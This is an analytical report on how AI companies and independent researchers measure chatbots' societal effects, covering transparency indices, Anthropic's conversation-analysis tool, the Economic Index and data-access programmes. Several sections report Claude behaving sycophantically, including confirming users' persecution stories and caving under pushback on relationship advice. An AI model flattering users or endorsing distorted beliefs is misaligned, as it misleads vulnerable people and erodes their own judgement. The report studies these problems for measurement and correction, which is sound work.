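Other reasons were practical. One evaluator said that most categories had no meaningful tests and that designing new tests took a lot of time. One non-profit lacked the staff. Another rented its computing power and couldn't estimate emissions from its energy use because providers wouldn't reveal even the data centre's postcode. The location matters because the same amount of electricity produces far more carbon on a coal-heavy grid than on one that runs mostly on hydropower.

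These interviews show what some people in the field believe, but not how common each reason is. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and then through those people's contacts. In their interview guide, the charts of declining reports also come before the question about why the decline happened. An interviewee who has just seen such a chart is likely to offer an explanation for it, whether or not their own organisation has cut back.

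A lack of methods can't explain the fall in environmental reporting, since developers had published such figures before. Reuel and colleagues blame missing methods for the lack of reporting on moderation labour, but this is hard to accept in full, because a company that signs the moderation contracts could at least report the pay and support that Solaiman and colleagues suggested documenting.

Fear of lawsuits is another likely motive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that good results on capability tests help sell a model, while published risks might help an injured customer sue. It also notes that developers have less reason to describe their training data while copyright holders are suing them. These are the researchers' inferences, not admissions by the companies, but they fit what companies publish.

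### What companies and universities study

A company might leave a harm out of its system card but publish a paper on it. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Their project is based at the Social Science Research Council, and three charitable foundations paid for it.

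Researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from the research database OpenAlex and the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They used an OpenAI model, o3-mini, to help class 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas they considered high-stakes. Because many papers had authors from several institutions, the researchers divided the credit for each paper. For example, if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper.

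| Area | Some of the search words | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | hospital, clinician, health insurance | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | misinformation, phishing, spam | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | finance, financial | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Influence on behaviour | persuasion, sycophancy, addictive | 16 | 6 |
| Commercial uses | hiring, marketing, advertisements | 16 | 5 |
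| Disclosure | model cards, audits | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 3 | 2 |

Together, these areas accounted for 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities'. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering systems, which are a large part of what keeps a deployed chatbot safe.

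The paper presents this mainly as a failure of companies, but universities didn't do much better. Work on behaviour made up about 0.4% of each group's output. Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, perhaps because customers complain when a product gives false information. Companies fell furthest behind universities on medicine and misinformation.

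The totals are probably too low. The search words for medicine don't include "patient" or "medical", and those for behaviour don't include "loneliness" or "companion". The researchers didn't collect papers from Meta's website, and they found that one of OpenAI's best-known papers, with 13,000 citations, was apparently missing from their data. They also left out system cards, so a company that reported its persuasion tests only in a system card would appear to have done none. The comparison between companies and universities is more reliable than the totals, because the same search words applied to both.

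Their conclusion that research on ethics and bias now gets attention only from academics is too strong. Universities do account for much more of it, but OpenAI published Eloundou and colleagues' study of gender and racial bias in ChatGPT in 2024, well within the period.

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a preoccupation with existential risk (the danger that AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). Both may matter, but counting papers can't show why people wrote them. If commercial incentives were the main cause, universities should have published far more on these subjects, since most academics don't sell chatbots. A simpler explanation for the universities is that companies hold the conversations and academics couldn't get them. Strauss and colleagues also make this argument, and want companies to give approved researchers access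 to records of how people use their systems.

### What companies disclose when someone asks

Wan and colleagues asked the companies directly. Their index scores each developer on 100 disclosures about its main model. For example, a company can earn a point for stating how much water the final training run used, and another for explaining where its data labellers live, how they are paid and what protections they have. The researchers contacted 23 companies in 2025. Seven submitted reports, and the team compiled reports on six others from public information. One company that declined said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

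The 13 companies averaged about 41 points, down from an average of 58 in 2024. This drop does not by itself show that companies became less open, because 55 of the 100 questions were new and only nine were unchanged. The researchers also made some questions stricter and added companies they had never scored before. Changes within one company are better evidence of a change in openness. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but disclosed neither in 2025.

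The index's findings on the environment support Reuel and colleagues. Ten of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental impact of building their models. The exceptions were IBM, Meta and Writer, an American company that sells to businesses. Even when a company discloses its emissions, the figure can depend on the accounting method. Meta reported emissions from training Llama 4 of 1,999 tonnes under one method and zero under another, which credits the company for the clean energy it buys. Both figures can be correct, but a reader who saw only the second would have a very different idea of what the training involved.

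In the earlier count, Reuel and colleagues gave Writer 0 for environmental costs because they found nothing about them in the public report on its model. In the index, Wan and colleagues gave Writer every available point for computing resources, including energy and water, because it filled in their questionnaire. So at least one developer had information that it was willing to share but hadn't published. Other developers may also have left out figures that they would provide if a regulator or a large customer asked. This seems less likely for companies that had the chance to answer Wan and colleagues and still withheld the figures.

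Companies were much more willing to disclose what their models could do than what might go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI met the index's standard for testing risks before release and publishing the results when the model was released. Only IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests.

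The companies' ranking depends on which harms and which models the researchers include. Anthropic earned 60% of the index's points for risk disclosure and Meta earned 20%, but Reuel and colleagues placed Meta well above Anthropic. Reuel's categories leave out biological weapons and cyberattacks, which Anthropic's reports cover at length. The index covers only one recent model per company, so Meta's thorough reports from 2022 and 2023 don't count towards its score.

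In all three counts, there is less information about what happens after a model's release than about the model itself, although Reuel and colleagues excluded most post-release topics from the start. In the index, companies earned on average 29% of the points for impact and 25% for usage data. Even these low scores overstate how much companies disclose about their models' effects, because the impact questions are mostly about which products use the model, how many people use those products and which governments have bought it. A company could answer nearly all of these questions without knowing whether its model had harmed anyone.

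None of the three studies reliably captures emotional reliance on chatbots. Solaiman's group classified overreliance as a society-level effect, a category Reuel and colleagues left out. Strauss and colleagues could find it only if an abstract contained a word such as "addictive", and Wan and colleagues had no question about it. Researchers studying it would probably start with users' conversations with chatbots, but companies differ in how much they disclose about those. Anthropic earned 60% of the points for usage data, OpenAI earned 20%, and Google and Meta earned none.

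## How Anthropic studies what people do with Claude

Anthropic has a research team, Societal Impacts, that studies how people use its model Claude. Deep Ganguli, a former research director at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, started the team on his own when Anthropic was still only a research lab. Field (2025) profiled the team for the technology site The Verge in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. Field counted nine members in a company of more than 2,000 people and found no direct equivalent at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big competitors.

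Executives rarely assign the team its projects, and the researchers often choose what to study next based on what they found in an earlier set of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once messaged Ganguli to suggest studying the economic effects of AI, not knowing that the team was already discussing how to do it. Most members told Field that they had more ideas than time. Most also wanted Anthropic to use their research more in its products.

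In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into a new Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark. The economists and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do, joined it there. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the combined staff at around 30. In May the Institute published a research agenda with four areas: economic diffusion, threats and resilience, AI systems in the wild, and AI-driven research and development (Anthropic, 2026).

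The team's stated purpose has also grown. *Anthropic Societal Impacts team*, an entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide directory, describes a technical group that "explores how AI is used in the real world". Anthropic's current page, *Societal Impacts*, promises to measure Claude's effect on how people think, work and relate to one another, and to use the results to improve Claude. The team designed its main tool to measure use, which is much easier to measure than effects.

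### From conversations to categories

That tool, Anthropic Insights (called Clio until August 2026), lets researchers study conversations in bulk without reading them. The following example uses the tool's real steps, but the user and the answers are invented. A user asks Claude whether to take a job in another city, and mentions the employer's name and a parent's illness.

1. The tool draws a sample of conversations, often several hundred thousand or more.
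2. Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions that the researchers have written. To "What guidance is this person asking for?" it might answer "whether to move to another city for work". Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
3. Software turns each written answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups the answers whose numbers are close together. If the question was multiple-choice, the software just counts the answers.
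4. The tool drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts, or merges them into larger ones.
5. Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, such as "Deciding whether to relocate for a job".
6. Claude checks the descriptions, and the tool removes any group whose description still contains private information.

The researchers see the descriptions and the number of conversations in each group. They don't learn who the employer was and can't find out whether the user moved.

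*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) tested the original version of the tool on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. The tool reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the company can afford to study many questions.

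Those results are two years old, and the accuracy figure covers only topics. It is much harder to tell whether a person is becoming distressed than to see that a conversation is about tax. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing the 2024 accuracy figures for judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, because the original tests didn't cover them. It also estimates that about 10% of conversations span several topics, although the tool puts each conversation in only one group.

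Anthropic applies different privacy rules when it uses the tool to catch abuse. For that work, staff switch off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised employees can trace results back to accounts. In 2024 staff found a network of automated accounts that was using Claude to produce search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern was obvious once the tool had grouped the conversations.

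### The Economic Index

The Economic Index, which Anthropic's economists now run, measures what work people bring to Claude and how much of it they hand over. Claude identifies the task in each conversation, and the researchers match the task to an occupation that typically involves it. Earlier editions used seven-day samples. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled some conversations every day and also sorted them by what Claude produced.

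Ordinary chats and Cowork, which people use for longer tasks, most often produced explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). About 35% of these conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. People delegated more when they used Claude Code, the company's programming tool. When the product was a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human instruction.

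Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much computation as those matched to the worst-paid third. Claude wrote more in them, but users also sent more messages. Anthropic concludes that this pattern looks more like AI helping workers than replacing them. The data can't support much of a conclusion either way. If a marketing manager and Claude together do what two junior colleagues used to do, the conversation will show how engaged the manager was but not what happened to the colleagues.

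The June edition also included a survey, which the researchers linked to respondents' use of Claude. They sampled up to 20 sessions per person and left out anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 respondents. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year. Over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job above 60%. The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and prospects.

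Delegating might also cause people to lose skills. Heavy delegators in the survey reported as much learning as everyone else, but Anthropic acknowledges that people's skills can erode even while they report learning more. Testing what they could still do without Claude would provide better evidence.

The Index doesn't measure whether anyone lost work because of Claude. A translator whose clients have switched to Claude may never use it, and would then appear in neither the conversations nor the survey. The survey sample also differs greatly from the general workforce. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic expects to learn as much about Claude's economic impact from employment and productivity statistics as from its own usage logs.

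In October 2026 the company studied jobs directly, but only its own. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring as its use of AI agents expanded. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The researchers suggest that Anthropic could be an early sign of what will happen at other employers. It may be, but a company that builds AI has unusual staff and unusual reasons to use its own product.

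### Conversations that may weaken users' judgement

Ganguli told Field in December 2025 that the team's research on emotional use was relatively new and would be a priority for the next six months. In January 2026, two Anthropic researchers and two outside researchers published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations that might leave people less in control of their own lives. The study used Clio to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations, which The Decoder dates to a single week in December 2025.

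They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't match their values. One of their examples is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. Claude might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts their beliefs. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about, which distorts their values. Or the person might ask Claude to write a public comment and then submit it even though it doesn't reflect their position.

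The researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what someone believed or did afterwards. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe problems. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives its rate as 1 in 1,300 conversations, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions, or roughly 1,150 and 250 conversations in a sample of 1.5 million. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

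Some of the patterns are disturbing even at these rates. Claude told some users that their stories of persecution were "CONFIRMED". Others had it write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying, and appeared to send them almost unchanged. A few users came back and said they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers could see actual harm only in these cases, because the users had returned to talk about it.

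The researchers also looked at conversations that users had submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why. Newer models might be the cause, but the kind of person who sends feedback might also have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings, and training on ratings like these could make the problem worse.

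A more familiar worry is that people will stop being able to do things for themselves. The study counts this as disempowerment only if the lost skill affects someone's judgement or ability to act on their values. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars doesn't count.

The study also did not examine whether people become more dependent over time. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether a user who wanted help with one difficult message was later asking about every message. The study therefore provides little evidence about emotional reliance, though it comes closer to the subject than most of the work companies publish.

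### Interviews with 81,000 users

Miles McCain, who built Clio, told Field that without knowing what people do with Claude's answers, "you're left to sort of guess" at Claude's impact on society. Anthropic built an AI interviewer, powered by Claude, to ask them. Researchers set the goals, and Claude drafts an interview guide for them to revise. Claude then interviews each participant in their own language, choosing follow-up questions based on their answers. Finally, it looks for themes and telling quotations, which the researchers check and interpret.

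In December 2025 the company invited Claude.ai users to be interviewed about how they used AI, what they hoped it would make possible and what they feared. Almost 81,000 people took part, in 159 countries and 70 languages. Participants reported large gains in productivity, but also worried about losing their jobs. Those worries were most common among people early in their careers and people in occupations where Claude already did the most work.

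Anthropic didn't ask people who had never used Claude why they stayed away, or how other people's use of it had affected them. Inviting more users would make the figures more precise, but would still miss people who dislike AI if they don't have an account or ignore the invitation. It's also hard to know how answers change when the product conducts the interview, since some people may be polite to it and others may tell it things they wouldn't tell a stranger. Repeating a few hundred of the interviews with human interviewers would give some idea of the effect.

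### The case for companies studying their own products

Anthropic's main argument for doing this research itself is that it has information nobody else has. Public collections of chatbot conversations can be misleading, and an economist who had only those could easily study the wrong activities. Tamkin and colleagues compared a million Claude conversations with two such collections. One contained many requests for image-generator prompts, and the other many attempts to test what a model could do. The largest category on Claude.ai was web and mobile app development, at over 10%.

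A company can also change the product. The best example comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In about 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, meaning it had agreed with or praised the user excessively. Telling someone their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing one side of the story would count.

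Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The team concentrated on relationships because many more people asked about them than about spirituality. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, relationship advice accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations. Users argued with Claude more often on this subject than on others, and Claude was more likely to give in when they did.

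The researchers identified the ways people put pressure on Claude, such as criticising its first answer or giving it a lot of one-sided detail. They wrote artificial scenarios based on these and used them to train two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. For each scenario, the model in training produced two replies, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave.

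To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other subjects.

The finding changed how Anthropic trained Claude, and Claude's behaviour then improved. It is less certain that the new training caused the improvement, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a lot changes between models. The company could test this by training a version without the new scenarios, though that would be expensive. Nobody knows yet whether users made better decisions about their relationships. Still, outside researchers could at most have published a paper about the problem and hoped that someone at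 Anthropic read it.

### Objections and Anthropic's replies

All of this research covers users of one company's products. Someone who mainly wants a chatbot for companionship may well choose a different one, so low rates of a problem on Claude don't show that it is rare elsewhere. The 2024 study also left out business accounts. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledged that their findings might not apply to other AI systems and recommended combining them with surveys and other methods. The company has since added a survey and interviews, which help show what people think but still reach only Claude users.

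A second objection is that Claude is grading its own behaviour. In the study of personal guidance, Claude graded both the original conversations and the replies used in training. If Claude doesn't recognise some subtle kind of flattery, it may produce that flattery as a chatbot and miss it as a grader. Training would then remove only the kinds it can recognise, and the measured rate of flattery would fall further than the real one. Anthropic's researchers checked a few of the grades by hand, using conversations that users had permitted them to read. Errors can also make Claude look worse, and in its 2026 guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic warns that the tool tends to overstate problems. Having both human graders and another company's model score the conversations that users have agreed to share would show how much the choice of grader matters.

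Anthropic decides what to release, and this is the objection it can do least about on its own. Field reports that the team's work needs the company's approval. Tamkin and colleagues themselves list competition as a reason for AI companies to keep usage data private even when publishing it would be in the public interest. Field adds a political reason, which is that an unwelcome report could worsen Anthropic's tense relationship with the Trump administration.

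Ganguli answers that the team looks for "inconvenient truths" and that executives have always supported it. The team's published findings partly support him. In 2024 the team disclosed that Anthropic's safety filters often missed translations of sexually explicit material and caught only 31% of the conversations in one group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The disempowerment study wasn't flattering either. But outsiders don't know how many embarrassing results, if any, Anthropic has held back.

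A company can also avoid an awkward result without suppressing any findings, by never asking the question. With such a small team and so many possible subjects, this could happen unintentionally. Anthropic (2026) conceded in August that the analyses AI companies publish "often answer the lab's questions" rather than outside researchers' questions. It responded with a pilot programme in which three outside groups studied their own questions using Claude's usage data.

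## What outside researchers can see, and who pays them

The three groups in Anthropic's pilot each studied their own questions using about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab studied how people divide work with Claude. Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab looked at how people seem to feel while using it. The non-profit evaluator METR tried to estimate how much time coding agents save.

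Anthropic believes the pilot was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. Two years earlier, in *Grounding AI Policy*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology in Washington, Nicholas (2024) complained that AI companies gave researchers no way to find out how people used their products. Nicholas suggested that companies could publish statistics, help users donate their chats or give researchers access to the records. In one form of access, the company would run queries on researchers' behalf, which is how the pilot worked.

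### The terms of the pilot

Anthropic chose partner groups with expertise it lacked, but also ones it already knew and trusted to handle the problems of a pilot. They wrote the questions and received categories and counts, but never saw the conversations. The sample left out business and API customers, so it could include an accountant with a personal subscription but not a firm that had bought Claude for its staff.

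The agreements let Anthropic review the work for users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the partners could publish what they liked, including findings inconvenient for Anthropic. They had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first draft. Anthropic then asked for some corrections to how the drafts described its tool.

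Anthropic's Societal Impacts team made the final decision on which data to share. According to Anthropic, the team altered or removed 1.8% of the open-ended categories for METR, 1.9% for Stanford and 3.33% for Oxford. These categories contained 3% to 4.3% of each group's conversations. Anthropic says it shared most categories that described misuse and withheld only details of how users had got around its safeguards. According to the Stanford paper, however, Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies. Readers of that paper alone could reasonably conclude that the published data contain no misuse, although by Anthropic's account they contain a good deal.

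The Oxford figure also leaves out an entire question, which Anthropic removed because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading categories. Anthropic may well have been right, but outsiders can't judge because it released only what the partners had received. Giving Oxford the results with a warning would have protected accuracy just as well, unless there was also a privacy problem.

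Before publishing the data, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They couldn't identify anyone, though they linked one category to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a category. That will make the data safer but rare uses harder to see. If the minimum were 500, for example, a harmful habit shared by 300 people in the sample would disappear or end up inside a broader category.

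### What the three groups found

By early December 2026 only the Stanford group had finished its paper. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude rate what could go wrong with each task. "Consequential" tasks affect other people, are hard to undo or carry high costs, while "high-stakes" tasks are irreversible or have major legal, financial or public effects. The two categories together made up 56% of the tasks. Legal and financial guidance had the largest share of high-stakes work, at about 24%.

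Anthropic reports in its summary that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential or high-stakes work, which is too high. Shao and colleagues' figure of 56% leaves out the 34% of conversations in which they found no task to rate. The share of all conversations is roughly 37%, which is still a lot, especially since earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

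In 72% of conversations, the person led and Claude assisted. Claude worked alone or with minimal input in 18% of conversations overall, but in 59% of those about making slide decks. When the stakes were higher, people wrote more and were less likely to use Claude's answer unchanged. But they substantially reworked Claude's output in only 52% of conversations about high-stakes tasks, compared with 60% of those about consequential tasks. They also asked for explanations more often in the high-stakes conversations. Shao and colleagues suggest that human oversight might be weakening where it matters most, although someone who asks for an explanation may also be checking the answer.

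To test the method behind these figures, the researchers labelled ten public conversations by hand for each question and compared their labels with those of a Claude model. The labels agreed 56% of the time at first. The researchers then rewrote the model's instructions until its labels all matched theirs on the same sample. Because they had fitted the instructions to those examples, the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the model labelled the other quarter of a million conversations. A few hundred new conversations would have been a much better test.

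Oxford's early results are correlations. People were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and pushed back more where it refused or disagreed. It isn't clear which came first, since a cheerful user may also make Claude warmer. The researchers also found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related in much the same way as in a separate study of ordinary web browsing.

METR's early results from the pilot suggest that newer models save people more time. METR had Claude estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, then compared those estimates with how long the tasks actually took. Its earlier paper, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), covered only seven of its own technical staff and checked the AI's estimates against 34 known times. The pilot gave METR far more conversations, from a period that included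 a model release. But transcripts still omit the work people do without AI, a problem METR had already pointed out. If Claude halves the time someone spends on a third of their job, the other two-thirds still takes as long as before.

### How a question can create a problem

Anthropic warns researchers about questions that force Claude to find something in every conversation. Suppose a researcher asks what Claude got wrong in each of 1,000 conversations, and 50 of them contain a real mistake. Claude will still come up with something minor for the other 950, such as a reply that was too long.

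Claude writes the titles for the groups of answers, and its instructions slightly favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". The researcher receives a list of alarming categories with large numbers beside them, but can't open any of the conversations to check.

Anthropic recommends letting Claude answer "nothing notable", or using a separate filter first. Either would help a great deal, but some errors would remain. If 50 of 1,000 conversations contained real mistakes, and Claude found all 50 but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would report about 98 problems, a rate of nearly 10% instead of the true 5%. Anthropic therefore advises against using open-ended categories to estimate how common a harm is. They are more useful for discovering kinds of problems that nobody had thought to count.

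Shao and colleagues avoided the worst version of this mistake by first asking whether a conversation contained any friction. They defined friction as anything that slows the user down, including a vague request that Claude asks about, and Claude found some in 49.7% of conversations. The researchers found that friction often led to a clearer request or a better result, so this figure is not the share of conversations that went badly.

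Anthropic's staff catch bad questions by rewriting them over several weeks. The partners couldn't do this with Claude conversations, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could read the text and see whether the categories made sense. Some questions that worked on WildChat still gave misleading results on Claude conversations, because people use Claude differently from the chatbots in WildChat.

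### Conversations that users have shared

WildChat's creators offered free access to chatbots in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) says users had to agree twice before starting. The first release contained just over a million conversations, from April 2023 to May 2024. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used a larger version that runs to July 2025. The chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so the users were probably more technically skilled than average. People who already paid for ChatGPT also had less reason to use them.

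Public collections of chatbot conversations contain material that companies may leave out of their reports. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that recent usage reports from two AI companies didn't mention erotic or pornographic content. Independent researchers also leave material out. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excluded explicit and adversarial conversations before drawing a sample of 100,000 from WildChat, but anyone who disagrees with that choice can download the collection and include the excluded conversations.

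The AI Observatory combines WildChat with six other sources, including conversations that people shared publicly and data from volunteers. It covers 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models, from 2023 to 2025. Its leaders are Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT graduate, and Anka Reuel, the lead author of the study that scored 186 release reports. In the MIT Technology Review article *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Reuel on the companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." In August 2026, the project's paper was under review for the NeurIPS machine learning conference.

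MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) reports that when the team applied the filter Anthropic uses to select conversations for its work-focused analysis, it excluded 48% of the Observatory's conversations.

| Subject | Share of the excluded conversations | Share in Anthropic's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% |
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% |
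| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% |

The finding doesn't show that Anthropic hid anything. Someone studying the economy has good reason to leave out sexual role-play, and Anthropic has published separate research on personal advice and on conversations that may weaken users' judgement. It told Guo that it writes its reports to answer particular teams' questions. The finding is still a useful warning against treating the Economic Index as a survey of everything people do with AI.

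The Observatory can also compare products, which no company can do with its own records alone. The researchers found more coding with Claude, more social conversation and role-play with Gemini, and more homework help with ChatGPT. They also found that people used Grok heavily for news and politics, and that misinformation was concentrated there. However, one of the seven sources consists of Grok conversations that users shared, and people may be especially likely to share a political argument. Some of the difference between products could therefore come from how the researchers obtained the conversations.

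Conversations in WildChat became longer between 2023 and 2025 and contained more small talk. The researchers interpret this as growing use of chatbots for companionship. That is plausible, but newer models might be chattier, or WildChat might have attracted different people over time. Following the same users would help separate these explanations.

The Observatory's small size is another problem. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) lists usage studies by Anthropic and OpenAI with about a million conversations each, and one by Microsoft with about 200,000. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found on Claude, the Observatory would contain about 19 conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs, too few to say much about who was involved or how the problem developed. People may also hold back their most sensitive conversations, so the actual number could be lower.

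Researchers can get much larger samples by recruiting people directly. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations from the year ending in June 2026. The researchers analysed 3.4 million conversations from the adults among them, well over 100 times as many as the Observatory has. About 22% of the conversations concerned health, including emotional support, which made up roughly 4% of the total.

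The Rutgers researchers also found that users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. Some may have checked the answer in another browser tab, which a transcript wouldn't show. A transcript may not show a user's purpose either. Nicholas gives the example of a request for an email about an unpaid bill, which could come from a fraudster or from someone facing an awkward conversation with a colleague.

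The Rutgers panel shared conversations for a year, so researchers should be able to see whether people who ask for comfort once go on to ask every night. This is a major advantage over Anthropic's pilot, which gave the Oxford researchers a single set of results that couldn't show whether anyone came back. The main doubt is about who agrees to take part. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used conversations from 2,626 Americans whom a company had recruited and paid. Payment may attract people who have no special interest in AI, but some people will still refuse to share a year of private messages.

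Other researchers collect conversations that people have posted as public links. *sharetrawl* (2026) contains 244,484 of these conversations from nine platforms, and its creators update it weekly. They built it because other public collections were 6 to 12 months behind current use and often removed harmful output. Posted conversations are more recent, but funny or shocking ones are probably overrepresented. People who post a link for friends may also not expect a researcher to collect it.

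### Access for safety testing, and rights to data

METR has much closer access to Anthropic, for a different purpose. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

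These arrangements mainly concern the safety of the models and of the companies' practices. METR's reports on the two companies that autumn covered how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and whether OpenAI could detect misbehaviour by its agents. Neither examined effects on users' jobs, health or relationships. An evaluator inside a company might be well placed to study such effects, but only if the agreement covers them and someone on the team knows how.

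Researchers without an agreement face legal risks. A company may also close their accounts, because testing whether a chatbot will help with self-harm can look like misuse. In 2024 Longpre and others proposed a safe harbour, under which companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test their products in good faith. Nicholas wanted lawmakers to protect researchers who build tools that let users share their chats without the company's approval. This protection matters for studies of social effects because a project that relies on donated chats can end suddenly if the company blocks the tool.

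Some EU laws help outside researchers get data. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, in many cases in a form they can pass on. Users can therefore request their chat histories and donate them, but researchers can't demand other people's histories. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. But it applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, and having many users isn't enough for a chatbot to qualify. The AI Act lets regulators demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, but it gives academics no similar right to users' conversations.

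### Who pays for independent work

Anthropic paid for all the partners' runs on Claude data and, when they needed it, for their practice runs on WildChat. The tool is cheap to run, so the sums were probably modest. The partners depended on Anthropic much more for permission than for money, since a university could easily fund another run but would still need Anthropic to agree to it.

Some outside researchers work for the company whose data they study. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026) examined ChatGPT's business customers, a group that Anthropic had left out of its pilot. They found especially heavy use among early-career workers. The paper discloses that Holtz and another contributor, Prasanna Tambe, were paid contractors for OpenAI. Being paid doesn't make the findings wrong, and these customers might not have been studied without such an arrangement.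 But other researchers can't repeat the study without OpenAI's help.

Companies also give grants for outside research. In 2025 Anthropic began offering them for work on AI's economic effects. Anthropic chose the subject before anyone applied, so an economist could choose which jobs to study, but a psychologist interested in loneliness would need other funding. Any themed grant restricts applicants in this way, whoever pays for it.

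Foundations pay for much of the work that companies have little reason to support. The Knight Foundation funded Nicholas's report, and three charitable foundations funded Strauss and colleagues' count of company and university papers. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a $500 million programme to give people more say in how AI develops. Foundations also have priorities, and a researcher who depends on their money may be reluctant to conclude that a feared harm is rare.

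Governments fund research through universities and national science agencies. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, for example, gives researchers computing power and data, partly with donations from AI companies. Computing power helps researchers test a model, but it is much less useful for finding out what users ask it.

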